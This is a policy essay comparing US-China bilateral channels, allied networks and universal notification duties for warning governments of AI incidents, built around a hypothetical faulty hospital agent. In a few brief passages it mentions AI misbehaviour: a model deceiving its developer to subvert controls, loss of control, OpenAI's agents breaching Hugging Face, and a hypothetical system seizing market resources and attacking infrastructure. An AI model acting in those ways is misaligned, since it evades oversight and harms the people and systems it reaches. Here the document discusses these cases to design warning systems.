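# Combining bilateral channels, allied networks and universal notification for AI emergencies

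## The three kinds of channel and the ways to join them

Governments can warn one another of a dangerous failure in an AI system through three kinds of channel. One government can call another directly, a group of allies can pass warnings among themselves, or every state can report to a common system that informs all the others. A combined design uses all three, so that a fast warning goes to a few governments and a slower one follows to the rest. Nuclear accidents, epidemics and missile launches already have warning arrangements of one or more of these kinds, but there are very few for AI.

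Suppose a company in country A sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and hospitals use it to maintain their computer systems. Late on a Friday, an update goes wrong and the agent starts changing passwords and locking staff out of patient records. The company sees the first signs at one in the morning and calls its own government at three. By then hospitals in countries B, C and D have the same problem, and none of them knows that the cause is abroad. B is A's rival, and the two governments have a direct line for emergencies. C is A's ally, and D is neither a rival nor an ally. A's officials might call B first, since B could mistake the lockouts for a cyberattack, and C soon afterwards. Whether anyone calls D at four in the morning, on Monday or not at all depends on what rules, if any, the governments agreed on before the update.

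### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes serious harm or threatens to. An alert is a message from one government or body to another that such an event is happening or is likely. The hospital lockout is clearly an AI incident. Cases in which nobody has been harmed yet are harder to classify, and existing law handles them badly.

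*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models, and found that both mostly require reporting only after actual harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which a thief can run a copy) becomes reportable only once it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer is the one party that can see the theft, but it usually cannot see what the thief does with the weights, so it is badly placed to learn whether it must report. SB 53 makes an exception to the harm requirement for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. In public health, by contrast, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require a state to notify the organization of even a single case of smallpox.

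Gomez and colleagues propose a flowchart of eight criteria with three possible results: international coordination, information or support to other states, or no international response. An incident goes straight to international coordination, with or without confirmed harm, if it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control over its system. For other incidents to qualify, the harm must generally be severe, and containing it must require more than one country.

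The designers then ran ten incidents through the flowchart. Five called for coordination, two called for information or support, and three dropped out. These three included an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin and a case of AI in military targeting. The targeting case dropped out because the framework accepts whatever exemptions existing rules make for the military. Ten cases that the designers chose themselves can't show how officials would behave in a real emergency. Still, the military exemption looks awkward for any channel between rivals, whose officials may worry most about misreading a military event.

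Alerts also suit only harms that have a clear beginning. OpenAI reported in 2025 that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This kind of harm has no single starting moment at which a duty officer could raise the alarm. For such conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose that authorities watch for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm.

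### Sharing, notification and response

Much discussion of AI "information sharing" mixes up three activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the clearest attempt to separate them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Forum describes information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge. It runs in several directions, depends on trust, and happens before any specific incident. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It usually runs one way, and a law or agreement usually requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering.

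The Forum is concerned with companies and their regulators, but the distinction also applies to governments, where "notification" is the natural word for a report from one state to others. In the hospital case, sharing would be specialists in A and C comparing test results on agents of this type over a period of months. Notification would be the message sent from A's capital at half past three. Response would be engineers withdrawing the update while nurses go back to paper.

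Keeping these apart matters in practice because participants will share less if joining a sharing forum exposes them to reporting obligations, and the forum will then lose the early signs it exists to collect. If definitions are too broad, serious reports get lost among trivial ones. Deadlines that assume somebody has already found the root cause lead to premature, unreliable reports. These are reasons to limit the first message of an alert between states to what A has seen, which product is involved and what to switch off, with corrections to follow.

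The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an institution that can receive reports may still be unable to act on them. This may matter more between states than between companies. D could get its alert at four o'clock and still be unable to act that night if nobody on duty has the authority, or the technical help, to disconnect the agent from its hospitals.

The Frontier Model Forum has an interest in keeping any reporting duties that governments impose narrow, because many of them would fall on its members. Its own scheme, based on an agreement that member firms signed in March 2025, covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and restricts how recipients may use the material. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. The scheme may therefore help six companies build safer systems,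 but governments should not expect it to alert them in an emergency.

### Three layers and three designs

A layer is a set of recipients, which can be two states, a group of allies, or all states. A bilateral channel is a standing communication link between two governments, with named staff and agreed procedures. An allied network is a limited group of states that share alerts because they trust one another or have common institutions. A universal notification duty is an obligation that any state can take on to report defined incidents to all states or to a body that informs them.

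In the example, D is an excluded state, meaning it is outside both the bilateral channel and the allied network and depends on the universal layer for warning. Even a large, rich country is excluded if it has no bilateral channel with the government where the emergency starts and does not belong to that government's allied network.

Each state has a contact point, an office open at all hours that sends and receives alerts. One office could serve all three layers, and there is a fair case that it should, since otherwise the official who answers the rival's line may not know what a colleague has just heard from an ally. Some arrangements add a hub, a central body that receives and distributes alerts. The hub could be a United Nations agency or an office that one government runs on behalf of many.

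These pieces fit together in different ways, and the hospital case brings out the differences.

In a hub-and-spoke design, all alerts pass through a hub. A's contact point sends one message, and the hub forwards it to B, C and D together, so D hears as early as B. The hub adds a step, and its staff need time to check and translate the message. A also can't alert one of them without alerting the others, and at half past three, with the facts unclear, it may prefer to wait.

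A nested design gives a smaller group its own fast channel while its members keep their duties to the larger system. A calls B and alerts its allies immediately. It must also report to the hub within a set time, such as two hours, and the hub then informs D. D hears later than the others, but it is entitled to be told and can complain if the report never comes.

In a parallel design, separate channels exist with no rule linking them. A calls B under one agreement and C under another, and has then done everything it promised. D learns of the fault from its own hospitals or from the news. Governments that build channels one at a time will end up with a parallel design, even without intending to, unless they write a linking rule.

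A nested design and a parallel one can link the same states, but only the nested design requires onward notification, preferably with a deadline. Onward notification means passing an alert sent or received in one layer to the states in the next. This requirement can conflict with originator control, the rule that a recipient may pass on shared information only with the consent of the state that supplied it. Suppose A told C about the lockout on those terms. C can then protect its own hospitals, but it can't warn D until A agrees, even if D borders C and the two share ambulances.

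### Counting the links

The number of links needed to connect every government directly to every other grows much faster than the number of governments. If *n* states all want direct links, each needs *n* − 1. Multiplying by *n* counts every link twice, once from each end, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Two states need one link, ten need 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528. With a single hub, they would need 193, one each.

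The gap widens as membership grows. A 194th state would add 193 links to the direct web and only one to the hub. Each contact point in the direct web also has to maintain 192 lines, with current names, tested equipment and some way to confirm that the caller is genuine. An office that rang the other 192 in turn, at ten minutes a call, would need 32 hours. A mass message would be faster, but the office would still have to take questions one at a time.

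A system that combines a hub for all 193 states, direct links among ten allies, and one line from an ally to a rival outside the group needs 193 + 45 + 1 = 239 links, only 46 more than the hub alone. The link count rules out a direct line between every pair of states, but it gives little reason to choose between a hub alone and a hub with faster direct channels among some of its members. Without the hub, the remaining 46 links reach 11 governments and leave the other 182 with no line at all.

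The arithmetic counts all links as alike and permanent, but links can end, and they differ in ways such as how much the parties trust each other. Edelman, who takes part in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI in national security, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue proceeds in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Governments linked on those terms may share a warning when both gain from it but withhold it when it would embarrass one of them. Ten allies can also withhold warnings, but they probably have more to lose by doing so.

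A diagram of the channels also leaves out who staffs them and whether officials are in the habit of using them. American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, primarily because of who staffed it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals need a habit of talking before an emergency comes.

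A hub is also a single point of failure. If the only hub breaks, all 193 spokes fail, whereas a broken direct link affects one pair of governments, and a third can usually relay their messages. The AI incident itself might disable the hub if the hub runs on the software at fault. A hub can also fail politically, because its director hesitates or a powerful member pressures the staff. A standby hub would raise the number of spokes to 386, still far fewer than the 18,528 direct links needed to connect every pair, but it would do little against political pressure if the same governments controlled both hubs.

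### What exists in December 2026

Only parts of this exist so far. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) give it only one sentence each. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, the AI result Bessent announced was instead an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Allied bodies share some information about incidents, partly through networks of national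 computer emergency teams. Membership of such a network does not prove that a country has agreed to share anything about AI, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, sensibly scores the two separately. Joint assessments of the most serious risks have few participants, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). No universal duty to notify AI incidents exists, and the politics are unpromising. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

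There are four positions on what governments should build next. The first is to start with the direct line between Washington and Beijing. The second is to start with a network of allies, and the third, which is more ambitious, is to start with a duty to notify every state. The fourth is to build all three and write the rules that join them.

People disagree about four questions: whether a fast inner channel delays the warning to everyone else, whether states will let an alert leave the inner group once it contains something sensitive, which states would still go uninformed with every layer in place, and whether small channels grow into wide ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a staged plan that depends on such growth. Two states disclose information to each other in a standard format, and other countries later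 join by using the same format.

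## The case for a direct channel between the United States and China

The main argument for starting with Washington and Beijing is that the United States and China lead in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, so one of them will probably be the first government to learn of a serious failure. Two parties are also easier to coordinate than twenty, and they bring fewer competing political agendas. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* makes this case most fully. Elmgren and Koh wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, after the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026.

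Elmgren and Koh worry about three kinds of emergency: an autonomous system that malfunctions, stolen model weights that spread across the world's networks, and a compromised system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. In each, American officials would need to quickly reach Chinese officials who understand the technology. The existing lines are poorly suited to this because whoever answers may be unable to judge a technical report, and the two governments share no definitions or procedures for AI incidents. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, also requires 48 hours' notice before a call.

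*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) made an earlier version of the proposal weeks after the Geneva talks of May 2024. It took two Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as models. The 1963 agreement set up a direct link after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. The Soviet embassy in Washington had been sending its messages by telegraph runner, and the ambassador later recalled praying that the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The 1971 agreement covered accidents with nuclear weapons and warnings of planned missile launches. Under Ruhl's AI equivalent, each country could also announce major training runs and new military systems that use AI.

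Ruhl's hotline would cover both military and civilian AI. In one of his examples, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the craft is doing is unintended. But a government planning an attack would say the same thing, so the message helps only if its recipients have reason to believe it, which is more likely if they already know the callers.

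Elmgren and Koh expect Washington to fear that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral mechanisms. They argue that neither government gains by making the channel conditional on concessions if both feel about equally threatened, and they see some signs that both do. In the United States, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, seems to have moved the Trump administration towards closer oversight. In China, the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. These are fair signs that each government is worried, but weaker evidence that the two worry about the same events.

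### What IAPS proposes

Elmgren and Koh give seven principles for the channel:

- Only the two governments take part.
- The channel carries technical facts about incidents, and officials use it regularly between emergencies to keep it working.
- Use is voluntary, creates no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage.
- It covers risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft or misuse by outsiders, and accidental effects across borders. Clearly hostile acts by a state go elsewhere.
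- Both governments recognise it formally, invest in it and provide for its renewal.
- Civilian agencies run it, because political quarrels may disrupt military links more easily.
- The two governments can later widen its scope, deepen their coordination or admit others.

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which the failure, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Because this definition requires only danger, not actual harm, it avoids the Californian law's gap on stolen weights. It excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

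A three-tier framework sets when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case. It draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing, reporting and response. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like something a regulator demands. The tiers presumably range from routine exchange in quiet periods to faster procedures once an incident begins. Officials are not to use the channel for attribution, intelligence exchange or disputes about AI governance.

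The ban on attribution makes sense if it lets a government explain its own system and stops the other from using the line to make accusations. In the hospital case, the most useful thing A can tell B is that A's own product is causing the lockouts by accident, which is a statement about who is responsible.

The State Department could lead on the American side, since it has experience running a similar link, the US end of a nuclear risk reduction centre. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers, would supply the technical knowledge. It already has agreements with the major American labs to evaluate models before release. Elmgren and Koh suggest the two bodies might share an office, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

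China's foreign ministry is the natural counterpart of the State Department but lacks technical expertise. Elmgren and Koh would therefore pair it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator, which oversees security assessments of models before release. The regulator could also lead, which would put technical experts closer to the channel. It is both a Party organ and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh would have it take part as a state body.

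These pairings would let a warning reach a technical official without first going through political leaders. That may be optimistic in both countries, because a message to a rival about a dangerous failure at home is politically sensitive, and the official drafting it would probably want clearance. The official would also have to know about the failure. Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, and that poor visibility could cause confusion when the channel is used. They would start building the channel anyway, since that takes time and AI risks are advancing quickly. This seems right, but the first version of the channel would carry only what companies had chosen, or been obliged, to tell their governments.

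In a later IAPS plan, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such talks that Washington and Beijing can keep them going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity staff, and the governments would build the structure in phases.

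This plan gives the armed forces a larger role than the first one did. Some of the cybersecurity staff would come from the military, and existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. Those channels are needed for cases like Ruhl's stray craft, whose behaviour no civilian regulator could explain. The drawback is that part of the arrangement would again depend on military contacts, which Elmgren and Koh wanted to avoid.

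### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

After the May summit, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Elmgren and Koh report that Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would begin discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. Progress was slower. On 4 September, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with Bessent in the lead. A day earlier, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted that the last official AI dialogue was more than two years old.

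On 20 September, Bessent suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Bessent argued that the world's two leading AI powers should be more transparent with each other. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the mechanism as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips were outside the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. China's official account of the meeting mentioned AI but did not address the proposal.

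Agreement followed within the week. Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on Xi's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the two relevant results: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. The fact sheet also stated that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua announced the same dialogue and channel in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but kept the term "artificial intelligence".

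The difference may only reflect presidential taste. It could still cause trouble for a duty officer, because the faulty hospital agent is clearly an AI system but few people would call it superintelligent. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. A separate military track fits the IAPS preference for a civilian AI channel, though this may not have been planned.

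Bessent returned to the subject in a New York speech on 10 November, covered in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times, and wanted it to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Such an exchange would be information sharing in the sense used earlier, and might give officials the regular contact between emergencies that IAPS wants.

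The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting amid fresh friction over American limits on AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened those limits three days earlier. The meeting still went ahead, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes AI talks can survive a trade quarrel. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview after the trip covers the understanding on military decisions but does not mention the incident channel. In that interview, Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

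Little is public about how the channel would work. The September proposal covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". An official on night duty could not confidently apply either phrase. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

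The public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As Bessent described the channel, a government could give the other "prompt" warning when one of its own country's models was involved in a serious incident, but reports of the speech give no response time in minutes or hours. His wording also doesn't require either side to send a warning.

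The choice of hosts may be the most important gap, because the people now running the talks are not the ones IAPS had in mind. An analysis from Fudan University in May, citing Reuters, noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were the main coordinators on AI. They meet often, and their contacts have been fairly stable, unlike the AI talks of 2024. But their job is to exchange concessions, so placing the channel with them would make it easier for either side to treat it as something to bargain with, which is the risk Elmgren and Koh hoped to limit.

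### The record of earlier hotlines

Washington and Beijing set up an emergency telephone hotline in 1998 and a defence line in 2008, but the public record of their use is poor. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

The defence link also failed in later crises. China left it unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon. China did not formally suspend the link in either case, but it retaliated for Pelosi's visit by cancelling several related military dialogues, which made the link unusable in practice.

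Ruhl offers a counterexample from 2020, when American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the senior US officer, reportedly used the link to assure his counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl also warns that most crisis communication is classified, which makes hotlines hard to assess. The public record may well understate how well they work, since successful calls are less likely to make the news than unanswered ones.

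Even so, the failures suggest a problem that better equipment would not solve. The governments could agree on a new procedure without the 48-hour notice, but the unanswered calls are harder to fix because Beijing seems to have used silence to show displeasure. Ruhl takes this history as a further reason to build a shared habit of using hotlines. That is reasonable, but the history is not evidence that the next line will work.

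IAPS responds by proposing a channel with civilian hosts, a narrow scope and routine use. Civilian hosts look like the weakest part of this proposal. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the 2024 AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but those talks still lapsed. After the Pelosi visit, China suspended climate talks, which were civilian, and cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren take as their model. Geopolitechs also judges that China treated the 2024 AI dialogue much as it had treated climate talks, as a pillar of cooperation within the wider relationship. If Beijing still sees AI talks that way, it may suspend them too when relations sour.

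The channel's narrow scope is a more persuasive argument. In 1999 and 2001, China had lost people in incidents involving American forces, and answering the phone might have looked like letting Washington off lightly. If a software fault were locking Chinese doctors out of patient records, Beijing would have more reason to answer, because the caller might know how to stop it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who see room for cooperation where both countries are vulnerable, as in cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology. The argument is weaker for incidents that resemble those of 1999 and 2001. If Ruhl's stray craft had struck a Chinese ship, for example, Beijing might again choose not to answer.

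Routine use would help modestly. Staff who speak every month learn whose word they can rely on, and if a routine call fails, they can discover that the line is not working before an emergency. Kelly and colleagues centre their argument on habit for the same reason. However, a leader could still order staff not to answer, and this would not break any commitment because the channel is voluntary.

### What other countries would get

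A more basic objection is that the design creates no obligations to third states. Suppose A calls B at half past three, B answers at once, and both capitals switch off the faulty agent by five. The channel has worked perfectly, but D still learns of the fault from its own hospitals. C is no better off unless A has a separate arrangement with its allies.

Supporters could answer that D still benefits if the call stops two nuclear powers from mistaking an accident for an attack. In the worst incidents, that benefit may outweigh everything else, even though the call does nothing for D's patients.

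Another of Ruhl's examples makes the gap harder to dismiss. China learns that the leading AI lab in a third country has trained a system that is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act, but the government with legal authority over the lab is not part of the call. Bessent's wording covers each side's own models, so it might not apply to this case.

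Elmgren and Koh reply that the channel should stay open to "broader participation as conditions allow". They set no date and name no conditions, so the two governments already in it would decide whether and when to admit others. Washington has shown some wariness. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the September agreement by writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Washington might still accept a few more states, since admitting them would be a much smaller step than global governance. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told ABC News that the mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow. But if those countries set up their own two-country channels, D could still be left out of all of them.

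Broader participation would help D only after it had joined. A clause letting either government pass on the technical facts of an alert could help D on the first night, without adding a third party to the line. Elmgren and Koh neither require such a clause nor rule it out.

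## The case for starting with allied networks

A network of allies could warn more governments on the first night of an emergency than a line between Washington and Beijing could, and most of its members would be equipped to use the warning. Allies already exchange secrets, so they have secure lines and staff with clearance to read what arrives. Secure lines matter because a useful alert may have to explain how to exploit a flaw, which governments are reluctant to send by ordinary email. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to improve how they share information on AI, partly through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

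Several allies also have public institutes that test advanced models. If one institute warns that an agent is faulty, another can run the same agent to check. Britain and Canada plan to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so the people sending and receiving an alert may already have worked together. Institutes can also find incidents themselves. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, lists government evaluators among the sources that brought recent incidents to public attention. The other sources were independent researchers, AI firms, and companies that AI agents had broken into.

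The most direct proposal for an allied alert system comes from Chan, Chris Alden and Corneliu Bjola in *G7 France*, a collection of essays for the June 2026 summit of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. They compare AI agents to thousands of self-driving cars on roads without shared traffic rules, where cars that each work properly can still crash because of how they interact. If agents fail this way, no single developer will see the whole problem, and governments would need to pool reports to notice it. The three want G7 members to report agent incidents in critical sectors through a shared mechanism, as the basis for a joint early warning system. They also want members to accept one another's safety assessments of high-risk agents, which could save time if an ally had to decide at night whether to trust another's test results.

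### How an alert would travel

In the hospital case, the company in A would call A's national institute at three in the morning and report the product, the version and what the agent was doing. The institute's duty staff would send the partner institutes a short first message, marked to show who could read it, and then try to reproduce the fault.

C's institute would set up the agent the way C's hospitals use it and see whether it failed there too. It would also call C's cybersecurity agency or health ministry, because a testing institute doesn't usually have the power to disconnect a hospital's software. The institute would send its test results to A, whose staff could use them to narrow down the cause and send a correction. Ten institutes testing ten configurations at once would probably find the cause sooner than one institute working alone.

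Time zones would also help. When it is 3 a.m. in Washington, it is 8 a.m. in London and, in winter, 5 p.m. in Tokyo. But the hospital update went wrong late on a Friday, so all three offices would be closed for the weekend unless their governments paid staff to be on duty.

The first step is the least dependable, because developers do not always have to make that call. In one incident that GovAI discusses, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Allied laws may therefore be less compatible than supporters of this approach assume. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

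It is also unclear which US agency would receive an emergency alert from an allied institute. CAISI is the American counterpart of the British and Canadian institutes, but its agreements with developers are for evaluating models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a June executive order on advanced models put the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role. CAISI may therefore not be the first to hear of an emergency, even though it is the US office that foreign institutes know best.

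### What the allied bodies share now

The institutes have had a common network since 2024, but its purpose has narrowed. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They compare testing methods and publish best practice. NIST (2026) says CAISI will use the network's discussions to advocate for both American interests and rigorous measurement. These exchanges would make an alert easier to understand,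 but they do not oblige any member to send one.

G7 governments discussed incidents several times in 2026. The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May (G7, 2026) covered comparing risk assessments and a voluntary framework for companies to report on their own practices, but it contained no duty to alert other members. Tanner and colleagues report that incident sharing was among the main AI topics at the Évian summit in June. In the resulting *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the G7 asked its cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing" about frontier models "as appropriate". The group consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. They might exchange warnings about an agent that was emptying bank accounts, but a hospital lockout would fall outside their usual work.

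The G7 also has a Cybersecurity Working Group, set up in 2024, which brings together national cybersecurity agencies and is better suited to such an alert. *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*, published by the French agency ANSSI, describes the group's role as sharing experience, threat analyses and good practice. The group met in Paris in May 2026 and included AI among the technologies it wants to prepare for (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

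On 20 October, the chair's statement from the G7 digital ministers' meeting called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about frontier AI risks and incidents, as reported by 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese news article. One option was a high-level group to coordinate the G7's four existing channels, which are spread across digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. Its role would include coordination when a serious and fast-moving development affected several sectors at once. The ministers did not decide to create the group, and even if they had, someone would still need to alert its senior officials to an emergency.

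Other plans are at an early stage. Canada's AI minister has talked to his counterparts about a new safety organisation, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that the finance ministers intend to rehearse AI emergencies in tabletop exercises but have set no date. These exercises may be the most useful of the plans, since they could quickly show officials which phone numbers they lack.

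The European Union goes further, because its members have a legal duty to pass on reports. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occur. Those authorities must immediately notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A provider could meet even the two-day deadline long after the hospitals had gone back to paper records. The EU has also deferred the act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note, and this probably delays the reporting duty too. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry.

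None of these bodies appears to run a round-the-clock emergency service for AI. The institutes have the technical knowledge, the intelligence agencies have the secure lines, and the EU has the legal duty, but nobody has yet combined the three. An allied network would therefore need new staff and procedures, although it could build them on existing relationships.

Those relationships came under strain in June. Days before the Évian summit, Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice. Euronews (2026) describes allied governments realising that they could lose access to American technology "at a moment's notice, just like everyone else". If C's hospitals had depended on those models,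 the order could have caused an emergency there. The episode shows that close allies can fail to warn one another when security officials are in a hurry, though it doesn't show that Washington would hide an accident from its allies.

### China's partnerships

China's nearest equivalent is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China and 28 other countries signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July. Asia Times (2026) was probably referring to those 28 when it wrote that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according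 to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The published descriptions of WAICO contain no terms on sharing information about incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as international cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI. The RCC, a regional communications body, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. These are summaries, so the full agreement may contain a clause on emergencies.

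Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. They also said it had few African members, but AsiaOne counted ten. Their doubts about its commitments look better founded. WAICO's members have less in common than the Five Eyes do, and there is no public evidence that they share classified material about AI.

WAICO's members could still come to turn to it for help. Many organisations use Chinese models because they are cheap and openly available, and if a model that hospitals relied on failed, their health ministry would want to talk to Chinese engineers. The two camps also overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, but neither membership gives it a channel for passing on AI alerts.

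### When each network has half the evidence

The main objection to building allied networks first is that the evidence of an incident may be split between allied countries and China. Tanner and colleagues mention that some firms combine American and Chinese models. Suppose a hospital agent uses a Chinese model to plan its work and an American one to carry it out. An update changes how the Chinese model writes its plans, and the American model misreads them as orders to reset every password.

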